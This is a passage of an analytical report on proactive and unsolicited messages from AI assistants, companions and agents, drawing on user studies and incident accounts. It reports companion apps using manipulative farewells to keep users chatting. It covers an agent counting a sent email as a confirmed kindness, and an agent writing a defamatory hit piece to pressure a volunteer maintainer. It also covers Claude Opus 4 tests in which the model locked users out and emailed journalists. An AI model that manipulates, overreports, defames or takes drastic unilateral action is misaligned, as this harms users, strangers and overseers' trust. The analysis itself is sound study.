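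The company's answers determine what evidence it needs. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish views that define manipulation by its process, by its outcome or by the norms it breaks. To check the process, an auditor would need records of how the company selected its messages and what it set its software to increase. To check outcomes, the auditor would need to find out what users would have chosen with more information and time. Tarsney estimates that doing this properly for a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. Checking one practice would take much less work. The company could contact a few hundred people who accepted an offer late on Sunday, tell them on Monday why it had arrived when it did, and ask whether they still wanted it.

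## What unrequested contact does to people

There is still little evidence of the kind a company would collect by contacting customers about an offer the day after they accepted it. In most of the experiments described below, researchers asked people to imagine an assistant or use one for a few minutes.

In a field experiment reported in 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues studied 237 people whose phones delivered notifications as usual, in batches or not at all for two weeks. Those who received three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. People who received none gained little and became more anxious about missing something. This suggests that predictable contact is better than either constant contact or silence, which lends some support to the daily briefs that several assistants now send. But the notifications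 came from ordinary apps, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when an assistant chooses what to tell them.

### Offers of help at work

People sometimes turn down useful help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether this happens because an unrequested offer suggests to people that they can't manage alone. They call the resulting damage to people's sense of being capable "self-threat".

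In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Half read that they had asked for help, and the other half read that a message had popped up offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and statements about accepting the help, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

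In the second experiment, 571 participants read about a fictional PowerPoint add-on. Some read that they had asked it for help, others that it offered to work on ideas and waited for an answer, and others that it had already drafted the presentation.

| Helper and type of help | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
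| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Add-on, offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Add-on, had already made a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in every comparison, by a full point for the colleague but only a third of a point, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, for ChatGPT. All the threat scores were below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant disagreed that the helper threatened her. She would also still have accepted the help. The paper's subtitle, "When Help Backfires", is too strong for such a modest loss of goodwill.

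Unrequested help was about equally threatening whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT. When participants had asked for help, the colleague was less threatening than ChatGPT and hardly threatened anyone. Harari and Amir suggest that people who ask a colleague for a favour expect to return it, which keeps the two on equal terms, and that this doesn't apply to software. They didn't measure whether participants were thinking about returning favours.

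The most surprising result for designers is that people found the add-on no less threatening when it asked first and waited for an answer than when it had already made a draft. With about 190 people in each group, asking first may still have reduced the threat, but by no more than about 0.2 points. Asking for approval still protects a user from an action she doesn't want, but by the time she can refuse, she has already read a message suggesting that she needs help.

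Harari and Amir also argue that self-threat made people less willing to accept help, but the evidence for this is weaker. They randomly assigned the kind of help, so they can say that it changed both ratings. But they only measured self-threat, without varying it independently, and did so in the same questionnaire as willingness. A participant who simply found the message cheeky might have given the helper worse ratings on both. A better test would be to reduce self-threat on its own, perhaps by first reminding people of something they had done well, and see whether they then accepted more help.

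The wording may have mattered too. ChatGPT's unrequested message began "Hey, let me help you with this" and gave no reason for the offer. A message that pointed out a mistake in the sales figures might be more welcome, or it might hurt more. Harari and Amir acknowledge that their scenarios differed in framing as well as in who took the initiative. They chose a client presentation because other people judge it, which draws attention to the presenter's competence. An alert about an internet bill reflects much less on the customer's abilities, although someone who prides herself on watching her spending might still mind.

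Smaller studies have found similar effects. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting in which an AI took either more initiative or less. When it took less, participants generally felt more ownership of the work and found the job more meaningful. They also felt better about the work when the AI was less competent, so interruption isn't the only cause of the discomfort.

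Ghosh and colleagues also describe a 2019 study of service robots that fits less well with the add-on result. People preferred a robot that guessed what they needed and let them confirm the guess over one that immediately suggested or took an action. Checking a guess may feel different from offering help because it doesn't imply that the person is incapable, as when a shop assistant asks a customer "Is it for a present?"

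If self-threat also occurs outside imagined scenarios, it should count among the losses in Horvitz's rule for deciding when to interrupt. Better timing wouldn't remove it, because a message that arrives at a convenient moment can still imply that its reader needs help.

### An AI that speaks first in a feed

An unrequested comment might be more welcome to someone who is only browsing. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studies people who find their social media feed repetitive but can't say what they would like instead. Its system, RED-REC, tells the user, for instance, that three quarters of their feed is food and fashion and that they tend to pause on travel posts. It then offers a few options to click, asks at most one more question, and gradually mixes new posts into the feed.

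Xie and Qi gave RED-REC to 14 people. Another 14 got a chat panel, run by the same language model, that asked how it could help and waited. Everyone spent 15 minutes with a feed that the researchers had filled mostly with posts on two or three subjects. The RED-REC group looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post, compared with 4.1 in the chat group, and found their system took less effort to use than the chat group found theirs.

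Only seven of the 14 people with the chat panel opened it in the first five minutes. Of the other seven, four said later that they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. This supports the makers' argument that an assistant which waits for instructions is of little use to people who don't know what to ask.

The RED-REC group rated the acceptability of their AI's level of initiative at 5.61 out of 7, and the chat group rated theirs at 4.18. The comparison is not entirely clear because one of the four questions asked whether the AI had intervened at an appropriate time, which is hard to answer about an AI that never intervened. Eleven of the 14 chat users said afterwards that they would have preferred the AI to speak first, although elsewhere the paper gives the number as five.

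#### Whether people still felt in control

Perceived control averaged 5.14 in the RED-REC group and 4.89 in the chat group. The p-value was 0.51, meaning that if the two designs made people feel equally in control, about half of such studies would still show a gap at least this large. Xie and Qi conclude that the AI speaking first "did not make users feel less in control".

Xie and Qi did not find a difference, but their study was too small to establish that RED-REC doesn't reduce control. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about half a point less control with RED-REC to one point more. A loss of half a point would matter, since it is larger than the increase in self-threat that Harari and Amir found for ChatGPT, though the scales differ. Xie and Qi would have needed about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large.

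In the experiment, RED-REC spoke first and also offered options to click, while the chat panel waited for the user and showed an empty box. A panel that waited but displayed the same options might have done nearly as well. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI speaking first.

RED-REC, too, only partly initiates contact. According to Xie and Qi's description, a floating button appears with a slight animation after the user has scrolled past about 20 posts, and the AI makes its remark only if she taps it. People who think contact needs permission could readily accept a design like this, because the user can ignore the button without reading the AI's remark.

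The participants sat in a quiet laboratory with no other task to interrupt, and the instructions invited them to use the available tools if the feed felt repetitive. Both researchers list email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media platform whose posts they used, so a replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence. In their earlier interviews with 12 people, nine preferred an AI that commented after several minutes of browsing to one that waited for them to press a button or one that commented after every refresh. One person said the version that commented after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

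### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A message meant only to keep someone in an app is harder to justify than help, which can at least benefit the person who receives it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes how companion apps respond when users say they are leaving, and what effects those responses have. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left, and they were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

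For the main audit, the researchers held short conversations on PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 altogether, and two people independently classified them.

The commonly cited figure of 37% covers only the five apps that used manipulative tactics, where 374 of 1,000 replies to goodbyes contained at least one. Including Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app whose replies contained none, lowers the share to 31%. Among the other five, the share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The researchers wrote the goodbyes themselves and always sent them early in their use of each app, so ordinary users may see such replies more or less often.

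The researchers identified six tactics. A companion might protest that the user was leaving too soon, claim to need her, press her with questions, hint that it had more to tell her, act as though it were physically holding her back, or carry on as if she hadn't said goodbye. The audit can't show whether a company wrote instructions for these tactics or whether they emerged from how it trained or adjusted the model.

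#### How long people stayed

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The software then had participants send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation with a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes.

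In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply on a fictional app, then rated from 0 to 100 whether they would consider giving up the app. The table combines these results with those of the audit. A reply could contain more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to give up the app |
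|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protest at leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", had the largest effect and is the source of the claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing more. The hint added between three and four messages and about 82 seconds. That is little time to lose in one evening, but a companion could use the same line every night.

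#### Why they stayed

After chatting with Jessie, participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they felt just after her reply to their goodbye. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other tactics, often to object, but not why they spent more time chatting. Enjoyment did not explain any of the tactics' effects. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but they did not enjoy the prospect of continuing more than the other group did.

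Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, though Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that some participants felt it. The researchers had expected this, because people seldom feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes ago. We can therefore learn little from the finding about a woman who has talked to the same companion for two years. A further experiment found no difference in the effect of the hint between five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, but neither is long enough for an attachment to form.

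The transcripts suggest that people also stayed out of politeness, a reason the questionnaire didn't cover. In 250 conversations where people wrote again after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. Some comforted Jessie while trying to leave, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight in the evening. They were behaving as they would with a person who made it awkward to leave. If politeness kept them there, this kind of reply can work even on a user who doesn't believe that a companion has feelings.

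Some of the extra time may be welcome, as when a friend says "one more thing" and then has something worth hearing. But the hint in the experiment came from a fixed script, and Jessie sent it whether or not there was anything left to say. It is a spoken version of the teaser about "your money", and it holds people's attention for the same reason.

#### What it costs the company

The results suggest that customers resent the cruder of these tactics, which might discourage companies from using them. People who read a reply in which the companion claimed to need the user, or held her back, were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. They were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued, though even for physical restraint the average was only 37 out of 100.

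The hint did no detectable harm of this kind. With about 190 people in each group, it is unlikely to have raised the intention to leave by more than about four points. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they didn't hold it against the company. The hint kept people longest and was among the tactics that least damaged the app's reputation, so a company guided by customer complaints would have no reason to remove it. However, these readers saw it only once, on a fictional app, and real users might tire of it.

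De Freitas adds that people were less likely to continue the conversation out of curiosity if they thought the company intended to manipulate them. This somewhat supports the idea that users can protect themselves against influence they notice. But noticing it doesn't protect those who react with anger, because they write back anyway.

The final samples in the three experiments total 3,458 adults, enough to leave little doubt that a manipulative reply can keep people in a conversation longer after they say goodbye. The size of the effect in ordinary life is less certain. The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the software told them to, so some may not have been ready to leave.

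### Why a farewell is not a cold message

When a user says goodbye to an AI companion, she still has the app open, and the companion's reply interrupts only her leaving. A message that arrives the next afternoon, after she has gone, has to compete with her work or her children for her attention. She may not notice it, and she can ignore it without breaking off a conversation.

The effects could therefore be weaker for cold messages. Politeness seems to have kept many people talking to Jessie, but it has less influence on someone who is not already in a conversation. People are also unlikely to open an app just to scold it. Curiosity is more likely to carry over, since a notification can hint at news as easily as a farewell can.

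But cold messages could also do more harm. A farewell message can prolong a visit by a minute or two, whereas a notification can start a new one that lasts an hour. It can also wake someone up, or reach them on the evening they decided to stop using the app. Guilt may matter more too, because some of the people a companion writes to after three days of silence have known it for years. The farewell experiments don't show which of these effects is larger, so the figure of 14 times shouldn't appear in an argument about notifications.

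### Sexual advances on Replika

A message can also be unwelcome because of what it contains. In 2023, users of the companion app Replika reported that its chatbot was sexually harassing them. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examines such complaints in Google Play Store reviews. According to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, the reviewers described unwanted flirting, sexual advances and attempts to manipulate them into paying for upgrades.

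The study found about 800 such reviews. It categorized 317 of them (39.6%) separately because they gave too little detail to show what had happened. In other reviews, people complained that role-play had become disturbing. *AI-induced sexual harassment* also mentions reports that the chatbot often continued sexual role-play after users said they were minors.

Drexel University says the researchers analysed more than 35,000 reviews, while Turney (2025), in *Replika AI Chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment, including toward minors*, says they drew on over 150,000. The 800 complaints are about 2.3% of the smaller number and 0.5% of the larger. Turney reports that the app has more than ten million users. Most of them never wrote a review, so neither percentage shows what share of users experienced harassment.

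People who review an app are not a random sample, so reviews could overstate or understate how often users receive sexual messages. Someone who is angry about such a message has a strong reason to write a review. But another user may be too embarrassed to describe it in public, and a child may not want a parent to find out they used the app. One person could also have had the experience many times and written about it once.

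A user's review also leaves out most of the conversation. Readers can't see what the user had written beforehand, whether she had chosen a romantic setting for her companion, or whether the advance arrived as a notification or in a chat she had opened. Most important for this report, the reviews can't show whether a companion that writes first makes more advances than one that waits for the user to write. Researchers would need the app's records to find out, and the users' consent to read them.

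The complaints are still evidence that the problem exists and of the forms it takes. A company that hears of sexual role-play with minors can act without knowing the exact rate, just as a car maker can investigate reports of brake failure without knowing what share of its brakes fail. The reviews also bear on what users have agreed to. A person who lets a companion write to her at any time has agreed to be contacted, but not to receive sexual messages.

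### The missing field trial

No published randomised field trial appears to have measured the effects of unrequested messages from AI assistants or companions on people who are away from the app. Among the closest studies, the trials by Kirk and colleagues and the month-long study of Day did not test such messages. Harari and Amir cite a 2016 field study in which employees often didn't use the help a workplace assistant offered unprompted, but that was long before assistants could read someone's email and write fluently about it.

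A company that sends unrequested messages could easily run a trial, since its software can already send different messages to different users. Some companies may have done this privately. But a trial that measures only whether people open the app would count users who returned out of guilt as successes.

For companions, researchers could begin with people who already receive unrequested messages. They would then only have to change or remove some of the messages, and wouldn't have to expose lonely people to new forms of pressure. A trial might randomly divide 2,000 adults into four equal groups for twelve weeks:

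- One group continues to receive the app's usual messages.
- Another receives the same number of messages at the same times, but in plain wording, with no hints and no claims of need.
- A third receives the usual messages, but only at hours that each user has chosen.
- The last receives no unrequested messages, although its members can open the app whenever they like.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the wording, and comparing the first and third would show whether control over timing helps. The last group would show the messages' overall effect. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, about 400 people would remain in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. That difference is slightly smaller than the effect on self-threat that Harari and Amir found for ChatGPT.

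The trial should ask people at the start how often they want to hear from the companion and how much time they want to spend with it. It could then compare their actual use with these aims instead of assuming that less use is better. It should measure sleep, loneliness and sense of control every week or two. Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who delete the app, because they are likely to include those most annoyed by the messages, and leaving them out would make the messages look better than they are.

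At the end of the trial, the researchers would explain how the company chooses its messages, let everyone pick their own settings, and check a month later whether they had kept them. If a woman knew that the companion's greeting came from a timer and a list of tested phrases and still left it on, that would be much better evidence that she wanted it than a reply to the greeting would be. The trial would also need a rule for stopping early if one group's loneliness or sleep got clearly worse. Adolescents may be more vulnerable to such messages, so they shouldn't take part until researchers know what the messages do to adults.

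For assistants, researchers could randomise individual alerts as well as people. When an assistant found something that wasn't urgent, such as the increase in the internet bill, it would randomly send an alert at once, hold the news for the next morning's brief or withhold it for a week. A week later, every user would learn what the assistant had found and say when, if ever, she would have liked to know. This would show how people value the messages an assistant holds back. It would also replace the invented numbers in the worked examples of Horvitz's rule with measured ones, including the increase in harm from the first message of the day to the seventh.

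## Whether agents may approach people who never agreed to hear from them

A stranger contacted by someone else's assistant has no settings to change and no contract with the company that made it, and may not know which company that is.

Strictly requiring prior permission would protect people from all unsolicited contact, but it would also forbid fan letters and most enquiries about work, which people send every day without wronging anyone. An agent might therefore claim the same freedom when it sends messages for its user. Two incidents, one friendly and one hostile, show what can go wrong when it does.

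### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent sent six paragraphs of thanks to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers and email accounts and publishes what they do.

Three days earlier, the organisers had told ten agents to do as many kind acts as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The instructions, which appear in full in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), didn't mention email or tell the agents to find out beforehand whether anyone wanted to hear from them.

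In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison used the project's logs to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, chose Pike as a "legendary figure". It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. This reveals an author's email address even if their profile hides it. The agent wrote to three well-known programmers within half an hour. The organisers had asked for proof of appreciation, but the agent recorded the email to Pike as a completed act once the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

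Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a stream of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He was angry about the money and equipment that AI consumes, and about machines thanking him for striving for simpler software. Guido van Rossum, who created Python and also received an email, replied "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, wrote that spamming people was not a kindness, and asked the agent to tell the whole village this and confirm that it had.

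Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, replied to Willison that the agents had emailed few people until recently and that the project had now told them not to send unsolicited email. He admitted it should probably have done this when they began writing to organisations for an earlier goal. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude agents had already tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most contained errors. Binksmith defended giving the agents email accounts because the project wanted to see how they handled real tasks. He also thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little time.

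He was probably right about the time. One email is brief and easy to ignore, so by Chomanski's standard it doesn't violate a right to attention. The content was mostly harmless too. The email named the model and the project and warned Pike that he was dealing with an AI system, so it hardly deceived him. It also asked for nothing, so it put no pressure on him.

The main wrong was the contact itself. The organisers asked for as many acts as possible and let software choose the recipients, and nobody checked whether those people would welcome them. AI Digest's summary of the week reports 157 acts by the agents by Christmas Day but mentions only one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which carries a warning about inaccuracies.) Silence doesn't prove that the other recipients minded. But with the illustrative numbers used earlier for Horvitz's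 rule, about one recipient in six would have to want such an email to justify sending it, and the agents had no evidence that nearly that many did.

Thank-you notes are also poorly suited to automation. They are worth little if nobody was thankful, whereas an alert about an internet bill is as useful from a program as from a person. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey responded to a similar email, signed by Claude Haiku 4.5, that praised him for creating the language Clojure. He complained that it expressed "an emotion unfelt".

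Even refusing was awkward, because a notice at the bottom of the email Pike received said that AI Village published conversations with its agents by default. A reply asking the agent to leave him alone could have ended up online.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make some of matplotlib's code run faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the new code to be involved in every submission.

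The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he had told it to look for open-source projects, propose code and check for mentions of itself. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The operator says he did not order the attack on Shambaugh or read it before the agent published it. He usually guided the agent with short messages such as "Respond how you want."

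The agent described its actions in a post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record and found that matplotlib had accepted a change of his that made some code 25% faster. The agent's own change was supposed to give a 36% speedup, so it accused him of hypocrisy. It published an article with his name in the title and linked to it in a comment addressed to him. In the post, the agent calls this a "counterattack" and lists watching whether he "responds or doubles down" as a next step.

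*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, contains Shambaugh's first account and extracts from the agent's article. The article claimed that he felt threatened by AI, had acted out of insecurity and was protecting "his little fiefdom". He says it also presented invented details as facts.

The agent's first contact with him was minor. Matplotlib regularly receives proposals from strangers, and although its policy excluded this one, closing it was routine.

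The content was much worse, since the agent had no evidence of what Shambaugh felt. The agent also missed the point of the task. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had reserved the task for beginners and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to fix the code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to adopt anyway. The agent could fairly have published its measurements and argued that projects should judge code on its merits. People often criticise open-source projects in public, and that criticism would have been legitimate from an agent that identified itself.

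The most serious wrong was the pressure the agent put on Shambaugh, a volunteer, by attacking his reputation in a dispute over whether he would accept its code. Muting the agent couldn't protect him, because colleagues, future employers and anyone else who searched for his name could still read the article. A right to attention protects people from messages sent to them, but not from messages about them that other people read. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

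Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a human ordered the article, since one person with a hundred agents could now do the same to thousands of people. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people can disguise deliberate attacks as software mistakes. Whether the operator ordered the attack affects how much he is to blame, though not the harm to Shambaugh. If he ordered it, he is responsible as its author. If he didn't, he was careless to leave an agent unsupervised with instructions never to stand down. He also let it run for six days after the article appeared, and by then he could hardly have claimed not to know what it might do.

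According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents the institute was testing used false identities to pressure a real maintainer, without success.

### Finding the person responsible

The householder in *Rowan* could stop a company's mailings because he knew who had sent them, and his refusal also bound anyone acting for the sender. Abramov likewise wanted one refusal to cover every agent when he asked one of them to pass his complaint to the rest. He succeeded because AI Village had put its name on the emails and its organisers answered complaints.

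Shambaugh could only publicly ask the operator to come forward. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without registering, so no company could switch it off centrally. The operator had also alternated between models from several providers so that no single provider could see everything the agent did.

Naming the model doesn't tell the recipient who is responsible. The email Pike received named Claude Opus 4.5 as its sender, and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. A more useful label would identify the writer as an agent and name someone who can stop the agent. MultiMail's *Frequently asked questions* describes a service that puts the operator's name in the signature and in a signed header of every email an agent sends. But operators supply the name themselves, so the label's reliability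 depends on how well the names are checked.

Some people have good reasons to write anonymously, and a rule that exposed every operator could silence them. But the recipient needs a way to reach the operator more than he needs a name. An email service could keep the operator's identity confidential, forward complaints, and suspend the agent if nobody answered. Shambaugh could then have asked the operator to take the article down without knowing who the operator was.

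Communities can also refuse agents in advance. Scientific Python offers model policies for open-source projects, one of which includes the line "Autonomous agents may not contribute." An agent can read such a policy before it submits anything. People with an ordinary email address have nowhere to post a similar notice, so an agent shouldn't treat the absence of one as an invitation.

### When an assistant has its own email address

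These questions will come up more often as ordinary assistants get email accounts. OpenAI says a user will be able to copy her dot into an email thread so it can find a meeting time for everyone. The others in the thread already expect to arrange a meeting, so a message from the dot takes little more of their attention than one from its user would. They may still mind that software is reading what they write, and the user should tell them it is there.

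OpenAI also suggests that a dot could keep looking for possible customers as a user's business grows. These people may never have heard of the business. If the user lets her dot email them, she is making a decision about their time as well as her own.

A user can give her assistant only the authority she has herself. In the terms that Rainey borrows from Hohfeld, she has a privilege to write to a stranger, which means she does nothing wrong by sending a polite enquiry. But she has no claim on his attention, so he is free to delete it. If he has asked her to stop writing, her assistant must not write to him either.

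Delegation can make an acceptable practice unacceptable, because the effort of writing used to limit how many people a sender approached. Suppose a salesperson spends ten minutes on each email to a possible customer and sends five a day, and each recipient takes 30 seconds to read it. The salesperson spends 50 minutes a day and takes up two and a half minutes of other people's time. If an AI assistant instead sends 500 emails a day with five minutes of supervision, the recipients lose more than four hours. Strangers who tolerate the first practice have not necessarily accepted the second.

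A post on the software company DB Pro's blog proposes rules for such emails from the recipient's perspective. Under these rules, an agent should say that it researched and wrote the message, name the public source that led it to the recipient, and stop after one email unless the person replies. It should also contact only people whom its owner would have contacted personally. That last rule would probably have prevented most of the AI Village emails, since Sage's staff seem unlikely to have spent Christmas week writing to hundreds of programmers to thank them. But only the owner knows whom she would have contacted, and she may overestimate how many people that includes. A daily limit close to the number of emails one person could write would be cruder, but a recipient or an email provider could check it more easily.

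The same post suggests that recipients could use their own agents to sort incoming messages and decline offers. This would save them time, but they would have to pay to deal with a problem the senders created. People without such an agent would still have to read everything themselves.

Willison wants a stricter limit, arguing that whether to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". In a later post, Willison (2026) criticised another experiment, in which an agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistaken orders. The suppliers had agreed to do business, but not to handle errors from an experiment.

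His rule would sometimes delay a welcome message. Suppose an assistant notices that a small charity's website is exposing its donors' home addresses. The charity would want to know, and an email to its published address would hardly be an intrusion. But the assistant can ask its user, who could approve the email in a few seconds. The rule therefore does little harm when the user is available and well-meaning, provided she considers the recipient rather than just approving a list of 500 names.

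### When the user may be the wrongdoer

Asking the user doesn't help if she is the one doing wrong. Suppose an agent is preparing a report on a drug trial and finds that its user seems to have deleted records of serious side effects. Regulators and newspapers invite information from strangers, so a message wouldn't intrude on their attention. But it is hard to say whether an agent should accuse someone when no human has decided to.

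Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes cases where the model contacted people who had not agreed to hear from it. Testers gave the model tools, told it to take initiative and placed it in scenarios where users were committing serious wrongs, such as falsifying clinical trial data. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic thought that such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. These artificial tests don't show how often the model would have done this in ordinary use.

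#### The case for a duty to warn

An employee who found the missing records would have a strong reason to report them, because patients could die if nobody did. The user's interest in confidentiality seems slight by comparison, and she has no right to anyone's help in hiding the danger. If the agent's evidence is as good as the employee's, it is hard to see why the patients should have less protection because software found the records.

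Automation may strengthen the argument. A large fraud has usually needed several employees to cooperate or at least stay silent, and any of them might talk. If agents take over their work and never report anything, a dishonest manager no longer faces that risk.

#### The case against

Even a very accurate agent could accuse many innocent people. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks for businesses, and 100 of those tasks involve serious fraud. The agents recognise 99 of the frauds and wrongly suspect only one honest task in a thousand. They would send about 1,100 reports, about 1,000 of them false. A regulator might accept that ratio if the true reports saved lives, since it can investigate before acting. A newspaper, or an agent that publishes its own accusations, might ruin someone before anyone had checked.

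An agent also sees only the files it can access. The records missing from the trial report might be duplicates that the user correctly removed, and she might have explained this only in conversation. And if people know that agents report what they find, someone could plant a forged document to have a rival accused. This is a realistic risk, since content from an outside seller was enough to redirect the assistants that Wang and colleagues tested.

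An employee who makes an accusation can answer questions about what she saw, and she may lose her job if she made it up. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, and its operator may not even know about the report, so investigators could be left with a serious accusation that nobody takes responsibility for.

MJ Rathbun's article is a warning against giving agents a general duty to expose misconduct, because such a duty would have encouraged this agent. The agent presented the article as the exposure of wrongdoing, but it drew a false conclusion from true facts about Shambaugh's work. In its account, it praised blog posts for creating "permanent documentation of bad behavior" and planned to document future incidents.

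#### Raising the concern or declining to continue

Instead of reporting what it has found or staying silent, an agent can tell the user, ask for an explanation and refuse to continue if the answer is inadequate. This works well when the user is innocent. If records are missing, for example, she may know why, or she may discover that a colleague deleted them. She can then report it herself, and investigators can question her as a witness.

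If she is guilty, asking her reveals that the agent has noticed, and she might destroy the remaining evidence or finish the report with another tool. Refusing keeps the agent out of the fraud but doesn't protect the patients.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its models to behave. It accepts that Claude might in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, once it had exhausted other options. But Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out for now, saying that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can instead raise concerns, propose alternatives, seek authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

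This rule is reasonable for now because agents can verify so little, but in some cases it will leave people in danger whom a report would have saved. Organisations can make those cases rarer by opening a reporting channel in advance, which the constitution allows Claude to use. For example, a drug company could authorise its agents to send any concern about trial data to a safety office outside the research team. The user would know about the arrangement before she started work, and the safety office would have agreed to receive such reports and could check the missing records before accusing anyone.

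## Limits in code, in model training and in user settings

Anthropic's rule against reporting users to outsiders works only if Claude follows it. A company that wanted more certainty could also block its agents from emailing anyone outside the firm. Developers can likewise limit a model's messages to users by training or instructing it not to send them, or by writing ordinary code that blocks them regardless of the model's output.

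One reason to rely on the model is that code is crude. Quiet hours or a fixed daily limit can block a brake recall as well as a television discount. But models also make mistakes, and a timer gives them many chances to do so. Suppose a model sends a message on 1% of the occasions when it has nothing worth reporting. If a heartbeat wakes it every half hour, it will send an unnecessary message about every other day. A program can cap the total by counting messages, without having to assess their content.

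### What twelve open-source projects enforce

The code analysis by Feng and colleagues shows how developers have handled this choice. They searched GitHub and social media, found 93 qualifying projects, and picked twelve that differed in purpose and design. They mainly compare four companions (Miru, N.E.K.O, Psycheros and pulse) with four assistants (GAIA, Leon, OpenClaw and Sentient). The other four are Letta Code, which its documentation presents as both a companion and an assistant, and three components that add memory or timed wake-ups to another program.

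For each project, the researchers recorded what the code enforces separately from what is only an instruction to the model in a prompt. An AI coding agent drafted the notes on three projects, and two researchers checked those notes against the code. The researchers wrote the remaining notes without the agent. They read the code but did not run it, so their findings show what the developers built but not how often anyone receives an unwanted message.

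In Sentient, code overrides the model. If the model proposes a notification at three in the morning, the program holds it until quiet hours end, however important the model rates it.

GAIA relies more on instructions. Its code checks a task's status before starting work on it. If a background run still starts by mistake, the prompt instructs the model to stop without notifying the user, but no code prevents a notification.

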